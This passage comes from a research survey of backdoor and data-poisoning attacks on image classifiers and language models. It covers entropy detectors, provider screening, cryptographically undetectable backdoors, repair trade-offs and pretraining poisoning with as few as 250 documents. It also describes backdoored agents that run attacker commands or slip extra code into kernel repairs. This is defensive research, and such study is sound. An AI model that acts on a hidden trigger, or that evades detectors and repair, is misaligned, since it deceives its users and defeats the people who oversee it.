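Luzon and colleagues describe their triggers as relatively easy to detect, and propose a detector themselves. It learns the typical entropy of a model's inputs or outputs from the training set or from trusted data, then flags anything unusual. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ

A made-up example shows why this works on a classifier's outputs. A model with 100 classes gives one class a probability of 98% and divides the rest equally among the other 99, so the entropy is 0.19. Suppose the model instead returns a patch of a stolen image, so that its 100 output scores are brightness values between 0 and 1. The usual conversion to probabilities makes them nearly equal, and the entropy is always above 4.4, close to the maximum of ln 100, or 4.61. A clean model's output may also have high entropy on a blurred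 photograph, but it will rarely be this high.

The detector found the conspicuous triggers in the inputs with almost perfect accuracy but missed the covert ones. The same test on the outputs caught the covert ones with almost perfect accuracy. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by hiding the trigger from an operator who monitors outputs.

The attacker also has to send many queries. On CIFAR-100, stealing one image took 27 queries, so stealing 5,000 would take 135,000. A detector that caught only one in 10,000 of these queries would still raise about 13 alarms before the attacker finished. A backdoor that needs to work only once, on one stop sign, gives a detector far fewer chances to catch it.

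Whether λ2 can be zero therefore depends on what the operator does. For the conspicuous trigger, the chance of detection is near 1 if the operator runs this simple test and near 0 if nobody checks. However, the test is specific to this attack. A small square on a photograph changes the input's entropy only slightly, and the backdoored classifier assigns a label with high confidence, so the output would probably look normal too.

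Luzon and colleagues recommend removing random-looking strings from language-model prompts, and expect that this will not inconvenience legitimate users much. That seems optimistic for programmers, who often paste in keys, file hashes and similar strings.

### What providers check

Large providers screen customers' training data and models, but the published checks look for harmful content rather than triggers.

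Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks for models that customers fine-tune through its Azure OpenAI service. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful answers in the same categories are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft lists no check for triggers.

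In its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI commits to testing every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice, propaganda and sensitive data. It blocks a model that fails too many tests in any category. None of the categories covers backdoor triggers. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

OpenAI evidently screens training files too. In October 2025 a developer complained on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Fine-tuning blocked*, that OpenAI kept rejecting their files as unsafe even though they contained nothing forbidden, and hadn't explained what sets off the block. One complaint is weak evidence about the filter's accuracy, but it does show that outsiders don't know all the criteria, so OpenAI may check for triggers without having said so publicly.

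Amazon puts more of the responsibility on customers. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers are responsible for the data they put into Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models, and AWS "may use" automated tools to detect violations of its rules. Bedrock also restricts AWS staff's access to customers' data, with some exceptions, under what AWS calls a zero operator access model. This is good for privacy, but it largely removes human inspection, which caught about 90% of patches in Liu and colleagues' questionnaires.

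A content filter can still catch some backdoors by accident. If an attacker wants a language model to produce violent text in response to a secret phrase, the poisoned samples contain violent text, and the filter may well stop them. But suppose the model sorts insurance claims, and the poisoned samples pair an odd phrase with the answer "approve". The filter would flag these samples no more often than ordinary claims, because they contain nothing violent or hateful. R_p would then be about the same for almost any phrase the attacker picked, and λ2 would hardly affect the choice. Whether the provider's screening gives the attacker a reason to hide the trigger therefore depends on what the backdoor does.

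Another weakness of testing the finished model is that a test must activate the backdoor to reveal it. If a provider tries 1,000 prompts and the trigger phrase occurs in one prompt in 100,000, the chance that the test includes the phrase is about 1%. Even then, one bad answer might not be enough to exceed the threshold.

All these services handle language models, while Luzon and colleagues were thinking of custom image services, so the comparison is indirect. The number of places where an outsider can try such an attack is changing. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Microsoft (2026), by contrast, announced in April that customers could fine-tune one of its hosted models from more than 13 regions.

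Providers are also developing checks for backdoors themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scanner examines the finished model, so it doesn't need the training data. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner needs the model's parameters and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into units. Unlike a customer who can only send queries, a provider that fine-tunes models on its own platform has both, and could check each model for signs of a backdoor as well as for harmful answers before deploying it.

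## How far detection and removal can go

A scanner for finished models, such as the one Microsoft is developing, looks for signs that known backdoors leave. An attacker wants to evade every scanner, so the question is whether the perceivable risk in the objective can be zero against every detector that someone could feasibly run.

A detector that flags every model catches every backdoored one, so the detection rate alone can't show whether backdoors are detectable. Cryptographers therefore compare how often a test flags backdoored models with how often it flags clean ones. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a tester receives an honestly trained model or a backdoored one. The tester may run any efficient program on it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no such program does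 noticeably better than guessing. A program that flags 30% of backdoored models must then flag about 30% of clean ones.

Indistinguishable models can still differ, and a tester with unlimited time might well find the backdoor by trying every possible secret key. The definition also concerns finished models, while R_p concerns poisoned samples, and some of the attackers below don't poison any data.

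### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the first theorems of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their attacker is a training service that keeps a secret key. With the key, the service can slightly change any input so that the model gives it the opposite label. In their example, a bank outsources a loan classifier, and the service sells applicants advice on how to change the last digits of the loan amount to get approved.

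The first theorem covers testers who can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoored model contains a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, so the bank's accuracy tests give the same results for both. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. The guarantee doesn't extend to a bank that can read the parameters, because this construction doesn't hide the signature check.

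Against testers who can read all the parameters and the training data, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved undetectability for two narrow families of model. One is random Fourier features, a classifier of the form

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

Training draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

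The other family consists of networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. Its proof relies on the conjecture that no efficient program can detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. Each proof assumes that a particular problem is hard, so a fast algorithm for that problem would remove the guarantee.

A customer who only demands proof that the service ran the right algorithm on the right data would miss this kind of tampering. To catch it, the customer would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from.

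The random-feature backdoor uses the same trigger for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the trigger is added can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an outsider can also efficiently find stronger alterations without the key. The backdoor is well hidden but gives its owner no real advantage over someone who looks for ordinary adversarial examples. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents a software version but leaves out the reduction on which the hardness claim rests.

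### Extensions to practical networks

Neither family resembles the deep networks that companies deploy. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers a class of neural networks and language models, again with full access to the parameters. It depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is still far from practical. Even the models without a backdoor in the comparison have to contain scrambled code.

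Two papers from May 2026 study standard image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove undetectability for pre-trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, under a hardness assumption like the one for random ReLU networks. They compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise in its parameters but, under a stated condition, gives the same answers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a noisy copy. Their own attack on both kinds of network uses directions that a trained network already contains, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

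Choudhary and colleagues also found that accuracy on ordinary images was between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points below that of the clean model. If the noisy copy answers as the original does, an accuracy test could detect a difference of several points. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as networks grow, without giving a figure for a network of a particular size.

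In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a limit on how well even a tester with unlimited computing power can detect a certain backdoor, because the backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution. The proof covers deep networks that meet certain conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses n inputs to m. No test can have an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100, the limit is about 0.1, so a tester given one of the two models at random would identify it correctly at most about 55% of the time. Unlike the other backdoors, this one is meant to let its owner find clearly different inputs that produce nearly the same output.

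### What poisoned data alone can do

All these attackers change the model directly or tamper with the randomness in training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026), Kaneko examined whether an attacker who only poisons data could get similar protection.

Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule V that decides whether an input is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for a trigger and 0 otherwise. An attack is poisoning-based if V influences training only through the examples' labels and the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. The backdoor would be cryptographic if an attacker could install V efficiently but no efficient defender could reconstruct V from labelled triggers and non-triggers.

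The proof that no such backdoor exists uses the trained model as a test for triggers. Once training has installed the backdoor, anyone can give the model an input and see whether the backdoor fires. Training has therefore learned V from the attacker's examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure to get an equally good test. Suppose the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires wrongly on 2% of other inputs. If 30% of inputs are triggers, the defender's test is wrong on 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4% of inputs. The attacker can't use a rule that no efficient program can learn, because training can't learn it either.

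Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. In the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard rule, the model has to multiply each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, add the products and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 is at least 512. The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers. Accuracy counts triggers and non-triggers equally, so random guessing scores 50%.

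| | Attacker, training examples | Attacker, new examples | Defender, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard rule | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Both rules had a secret key, so secrecy alone doesn't protect a backdoor. Three published attacks on text, including BITE, gave similar results, with the defender's accuracy within two points of the attacker's.

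The result limits the cryptographic constructions to attackers who control more than labels. Kaneko sorts earlier work by how the secret enters the model, and every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route other than the labels, such as the parameters or the random numbers. An attacker who supplies only data can still design the poisoned images around a secret, and the result doesn't cover such attacks because the definition excludes them. The definition also excludes attacks that use a fainter trigger in training than afterwards, because the triggered inputs then follow different distributions during and after training.

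The theorem also doesn't show that defenders can detect every data-only attack. It concerns reconstructing the rule, and it assumes that the defender starts with labelled triggers and so already knows there is a backdoor. Kaneko also tried getting the labels from an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the backdoor needed one or two secret strings in the input, but when it needed ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

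Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already suggested that poisoned data would probably not meet their standard of undetectability. They based this on the success of existing statistical defences, not on a proof.

### When a trigger is also a feature

A more basic problem with inspecting the data, which more computing power would not solve, is that poisoned examples can be correctly labelled and similar to those an honest contributor could supply. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and left their correct labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained classifier more likely to label them "cat".

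Some triggers exist without any poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. The survey's detector should return 1 for a malicious sample, but whether a sample is malicious here depends on who put the pattern in the data and why, which no detector can determine from the image.

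Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some existing defences assume that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean images. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, for example by using a trigger that isn't small, such as the hats.

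Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with the feature when k training images have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working trigger should have high strength at some k, because a fairly small number of poisoned samples takes the attack from failure to success. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to single out the planted one.

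One defence estimates how strongly training images influence one another and removes those with the highest scores. It was tested against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, the estimates came from 100,000 networks trained on random parts of the poisoned data, and 10% or 20% of the images were removed. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was 83–85%, up from 11–76%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older defence, which assumes that poisoned samples don't help with clean ones, lost less accuracy on clean images and did at least as well against most of the attacks. But against a simple clean-label attack with 10% poisoning, it left accuracy on triggered images at 71%.

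The strongest-feature assumption initially failed for one dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning. A random half of the data contained so many poisoned samples that adding another made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using random 30% subsets fixed the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the failure by checking their estimates against the true list of poisoned images, which a real defender wouldn't have.

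### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that treats every model in the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The idea comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program does addition and subtraction modulo n, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user can find x + y by picking a random number u and using the program to compute x + u, y − u and the sum of those two results, in which u cancels out. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. This works even if the program always gets x + y wrong when computing it directly.

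A similar method works for a model whose true labels follow a linear function. Let x* be the input of interest, which an attacker may have chosen. The defender draws two random points on a straight line with x*, each of which follows the distribution of ordinary inputs, and runs the model on both. If the points are 5 and 10 units from x* in the same direction and the model outputs 13 and 23, the label rises by 2 per unit, so the label at x* should be 3. The defender never uses the model's output at x*. Repeating this and taking the median protects against the few points where the model is wrong.

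The method needs no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, the number of values in an input. But small errors in the model's answers grow when the defender extends the line back to x*. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the model must be nearly 16,000 times as accurate as the final answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy in a second theorem, which assumes that noise in the true labels is harmless. They also give a method that produces a complete clean model for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

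In each case, security means that the result is nearly the same as that of a clean model which the defender specified independently of the attacker. The supplied model has to be accurate on ordinary data, which the defender can check with a test set. The defender has to take on trust only an assumption about the true data, for example that the labels are close to a linear function. An attacker can't make this assumption false by designing a cleverer trigger. But it is a strong assumption for photographs, because researchers have almost no formal description of how image data are distributed, as Khaddaj and colleagues note.

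Randomised smoothing is easier to use on images. The defender averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input, which neutralises triggers that are much smaller than the noise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed this defence and warned that an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. More noise also makes the model less accurate. A malicious trainer could also corrupt the answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so averaging them wouldn't help. The line method avoids this because its random points follow the distribution of ordinary inputs instead of staying close to x*.

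### Surviving repair

Defenders usually try to remove a backdoor by retraining the suspect model on a small amount of trusted data. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that an attacker who prepares for this retraining becomes easier to detect. Poisoning more samples makes the backdoor harder to remove but also easier to detect.

Their detector examines finished models, here backdoored with the BadNets patch. The last column below gives the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

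| Dataset | Poisoned samples | Attack success | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, repair with 500 trusted images, 1% of the training set, reduced the success rates of six attacks to 4% or less. On ImageNet, repair with 1% left success rates of up to 48%, while 2.5%, or about 31,000 images, reduced all six to 5% or less. Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each repair once benign accuracy had fallen by 2 percentage points, so the 2% maximum loss they report is a limit they set. Repair lowered benign accuracy by about 1 point for a CIFAR-10 model whose training data contained 10 poisoned samples, and by almost 2 points for a model with 2,000.

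CLIP, a larger model that learns from images and their captions, was harder to repair. Most backdoors survived retraining with 1% trusted data, and removing them completely often lowered accuracy more, by up to 8%. The detector could still reliably identify the model as backdoored, so a defender could at least reject it.

The trade-off is less of a problem for an attacker who knows the defence. One attack designed to resist repair still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, although it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled the parameters kept a success rate of at least 75% with a detectability of no more than 0.66. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from varying the number of poisoned samples. Each figure in the comparison of repair methods comes from a single run.

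The three-term objective has no place for survival, because R_b measures the backdoor before anyone tries to repair the model. If repair changes the parameters from w to w̃, a fourth risk could be

R_v = E[I{C_w̃(x′) ≠ S(y)}]

where C_w̃ is the repaired model's answer. R_v is the rate at which the trigger fails after repair, and it would need its own weight, λ3. (LADDER's robustness score measures something else, namely whether the trigger survives changes to the image.)

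Adding this term can change which attack is best. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Lukas and Kerschbaum, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend gave almost the same benign accuracy. They repaired the models by retraining them on 500 clean images with a penalty on large parameters.

| | Success before repair | Success after repair | R_b | R_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Patch | 100% | 12% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Adap-Blend | 94% | 45% | 0.06 | 0.55 |

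Leaving detectability aside, an attacker who expects no repair would choose Adap-Patch, and one who expects this repair would choose Adap-Blend.

An attacker who controls the parameters can, in theory, make a backdoor survive any amount of retraining by gradient descent. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. A customer would presumably notice that retraining had no effect and could discard the model. It is not yet known whether the backdoors that are undetectable with full access to the parameters can also survive retraining.

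### How far to trust reported defences

Published success rates for defences are often hard to generalise. Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 58% covered attackers who adapt to the defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Just nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs, which matters because a defence can stop any backdoor by making the model useless.

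Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, reduced attack success to 1% or less while keeping accuracy high, at roughly 66–80%. The others left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, Metasift stopped the harder triggers only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

Results for the same defence also vary between studies. Neural Attention Distillation, which retrains a model using a fine-tuned copy as its teacher, was the best defence overall on CIFAR-100 in these experiments, leaving an average attack success rate of about 25%. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's CIFAR-10 tests, it left success rates between 26% and 100% with 500 clean images. The datasets and settings differ, so the results could both be correct, but a buyer who read only one of the papers would get a misleading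 impression of the defence.

### The detector as the defender's choice

The survey's objective treats D as fixed, but a defender can change detectors in response to likely attacks. Suppose a defender has time for only one check, of either the images or the model's features, and an attacker can use a patch or a faint pattern. In this made-up example, the chances of detection are:

| | Image check | Feature check |
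|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90% | 20% |
| Faint pattern | 10% | 70% |

If the defender always checks the images, an attacker who knows this can use the faint pattern and face only a 10% risk of detection. If the defender always checks the features, the attacker can use the patch and face a 20% risk. A defender who chooses at random, checking the images 38% of the time and the features otherwise, has about a 47% chance of detecting either trigger. An attacker who chooses at random, using the patch 46% of the time and the faint pattern otherwise, faces the same 47% risk under either check. When both sides use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

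Kallas, Le Roux and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic safeguarding*, model a backdoor attack as a game of this kind, although their defender filters inputs instead of flagging them. The attacker chooses how strong the trigger is in training and in use, and in some versions how many samples to poison. The defender estimates the trigger and chooses how strongly to subtract it from every input. In the most flexible version, the defender also chooses how often to apply the filter. The attacker's payoff is

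u_A = attack success rate, if benign accuracy is above a set minimum, and 0 otherwise

and the defender's payoff is −u_A. The minimum plays the same role as the target accuracy a* for an outsourced model.

In this model, a stronger attack also gives the defender more information. The true trigger's share of the defender's estimate is the fraction of the target class that is poisoned multiplied by the trigger's strength in training, and the rest is noise. Poisoning 20% of the class at a strength of 0.1 gives a share of 0.02, and poisoning 80% at a strength of 0.5 gives 0.4. In the simulations, using full power wasn't always the best strategy for either side. An attacker may therefore choose a weaker attack even when nobody is trying to identify individual poisoned samples.

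Kallas and colleagues, however, measure benign accuracy after the defence has acted, so a defender can reduce the attacker's payoff to zero, the defender's best possible result, by filtering so heavily that accuracy falls below the minimum. A more realistic payoff would penalise the defender for lost accuracy and for the cost of running the defence, and the game would then no longer be zero-sum.

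## The three risks in language models

Kallas and colleagues calculate their payoffs by counting labels, as the survey does for its risks. A language model has no fixed list of labels. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many different texts can be good answers to the same prompt, so counting successes and failures requires a rule for telling them apart.

One way to adapt the risks is to write f_w(x) for the model's answer to prompt x and add two graders. Q_k returns 1 if the answer succeeds at task k, and J returns 1 if it does what the attacker wanted. Both return 0 otherwise. The risks become:

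- Standard risk: R_s = Σ π_k·E[1 − Q_k(x, f_w(x))], where the task weights π_k add up to 1
- Backdoor risk: R_b = E[1 − J(x′, f_w(x′))]
- Perceivable risk: R_p = E[D(x′, y′)], where y′ is the text that the attacker pairs with x′ in training

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the first two averages are taken over repeated answers to the same prompt as well as over different prompts. With a single task and one correct label per input, R_s and R_b reduce to the survey's formulas. R_p still differs because this detector takes the whole training example as input, which is also what a curator would review.

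### Ordinary performance over many tasks

A developer might test a language model on translation, arithmetic and programming, and R_s depends on the weight given to each task. As with the classes of an image classifier, a small drop in the average score can hide a large drop on one task, which matters to a customer who uses the model only for that task.

For agents, models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks, the grader is usually a test of the finished work. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, uses both held-out tasks of the kind seen in training and a separate set of terminal tasks, TerminalBench-Lite. The separate set is useful because training on an attacker's examples could preserve performance on similar tasks while harming it elsewhere.

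A text answer can also satisfy both graders at once, which a class label can't. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post from the security company AISLE, describes models trained to repair vulnerable code. On most projects they only made the repair, but on Linux kernel code they made a correct repair and also inserted a harmless line that prints a message. When a green car activates the survey's semantic backdoor, the classifier necessarily gets the car wrong. The kernel repair is still correct, so the backdoor can activate on ordinary inputs without raising R_s, unless the grader penalises changes that nobody asked for.

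### Deciding whether the backdoor worked

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities needed several different versions of J. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested three behaviours:

| Behaviour after the trigger | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Perplexity rises by more than 50 |
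| Switching from English to German | The language of the answer changes |
| Complying with a harmful request | Another language model, GPT-4o, judges that the answer complies |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_n, it is

exp(−(1/n)·Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 70 means that the tokens are on average as hard to predict as a choice among 70 equally likely ones. Any gibberish output counts as a success for this attack, so there is an enormous set of acceptable outputs instead of the single target label S(y). The threshold of 50 is a judgement about when text has noticeably deteriorated.

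Grader errors distort R_b, especially when the backdoor rarely works. Suppose J correctly marks 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate is 0.95·a + 0.05·(1 − a). A true rate of 90% is measured as 86%, which is close enough for most purposes, but a true rate of 1.4% is measured as 6.3%, and most of those recorded successes are errors. A direct check, such as whether the agent ran a particular command, avoids much of this problem.

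Souly and colleagues also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally. The three risks do not measure this. A backdoor that responds to many similar phrases could have low R_s and R_b in a test that contains none of them, and then be exposed when a user happens to type one.

### Detectability without pixel distance

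Changing "movie" to "film" in a review takes five single-character edits, and few readers would notice. Inserting the meaningless word "cf" takes three, including the space, and looks odd. The smaller change is easier to notice, so a limit on edit distance is a poor substitute for a reader's judgement. Counting changed words doesn't help either, because both edits affect one word.

In AISLE's example, the models recognise kernel code from its file paths and style, so the triggered input is ordinary kernel code with nothing inserted (x′ = x). A filter that looks for strange strings in prompts would detect nothing. A curator could still notice the extra line in the training answers, which is why D needs to take y′ as well as x′ as input. In the gibberish attack, the trigger is short, but the hundreds of random tokens that follow it would stand out to anyone who opened the document.

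Testing the finished model is harder because, according to Microsoft, a backdoored language model behaves normally under almost all conditions. The company's scanner therefore looks for evidence inside the model. AI News reports that it relies on memorised training data that the model leaks and on unusual patterns of attention, and that it works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the intended output. As with images, a trigger that looks harmless can still leave such traces in the model.

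### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues' main experiment concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from text collected mostly from the public web. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. Under that assumption, the number of poisoned documents grows with model size, because larger models normally train on more text.

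The researchers fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

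The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's charts for the final part of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
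| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack didn't weaken. The smallest model learned the backdoor last and responded least. With 500 documents, the four sizes were almost indistinguishable and ended with rises of about 355 to 460. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description of these results, though the evidence is a little clearer at 500 documents than at the more widely quoted 250.

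To test the language-switching backdoor, the researchers resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a halfway point, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate. In the runs chosen for further testing, attack success reached almost 100% without harming accuracy on clean or near-trigger prompts. When training then continued on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed in.

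In the third experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success for a given number of poisoned samples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama models did about as well on standard language benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

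The experiment always used equal numbers of poisoned samples and harmful requests with refusals. The extra data consisted of harmless instructions, which don't conflict with the backdoor. The results therefore show that adding unrelated data barely weakens the backdoor, but not what would happen if a developer added thousands more refusals.

The study also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier research found harder to plant than gibberish.

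### The poisoning rate, λ1 and stealth

As before, adding m poisoned samples to N clean ones gives λ1 = m/N in ordinary training. For language models, this ratio is better measured in tokens than in documents, because training typically averages the loss over tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, λ1 is about 0.000035 for the smallest model and 0.0000016 for the largest. If λ1 determined how well the backdoor worked, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

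Part of the explanation is that the two tasks hardly compete, because the trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text. Even a tiny weight can then be enough, as with the patch on CIFAR-10. The length of training probably matters too. Pretraining often passes through the data about once. Doubling the clean data then halves the average share of poison in each update but doubles the number of updates, so the model still trains on all m poisoned documents. The formula for λ1 describes the objective at each update and doesn't account for the number of updates.

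Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that contain poison. When they packed many poisoned samples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, which fits this hypothesis. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset dilution by clean data.

The poisoning rate is an equally poor measure of stealth, because its effect depends on how the defender searches. Suppose clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens. The training set then has about 7 million documents for the smallest model and about 155 million for the largest. A curator who read 10,000 documents at random would have roughly a 30% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in the smaller set, but only a 1.6% chance in the larger one.

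A program that checks every document doesn't depend on chance in this way, but false alarms are an even bigger problem than they are with images. A program that flagged only 0.1% of clean documents would raise about 155,000 false alarms in the larger set.

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It also argues that the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their text into a training set at all. The finding about document counts doesn't remove that obstacle.

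Backdoor theory is less developed for generative models than for classifiers. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* extends its bounds on clean and triggered risk to generative models. Wang, Xian and colleagues describe this extension as the first theoretical treatment of backdoors in such models. The analysis assumes a constant trigger, so it applies better to a trigger that is a fixed phrase than to one that is a broad context, such as kernel code.

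### From gibberish to actions

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a backdoor could produce a more complex behaviour and whether it could survive post-training, two of the questions that Souly and colleagues had left open. Zhang pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then trained each on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine.

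The backdoor survived, and with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model ran the command on about 92% of triggered prompts and behaved normally on clean ones. Attack success increased with model size and was still above zero when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned.

The 0.1% rate is much higher than in the gibberish experiment, where 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and an even smaller share of the larger models'. Zhang's results don't contradict the near-constant count, since the number required could stay the same across model sizes and still be higher for a harder behaviour. But they also don't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a reliable backdoor of this kind.

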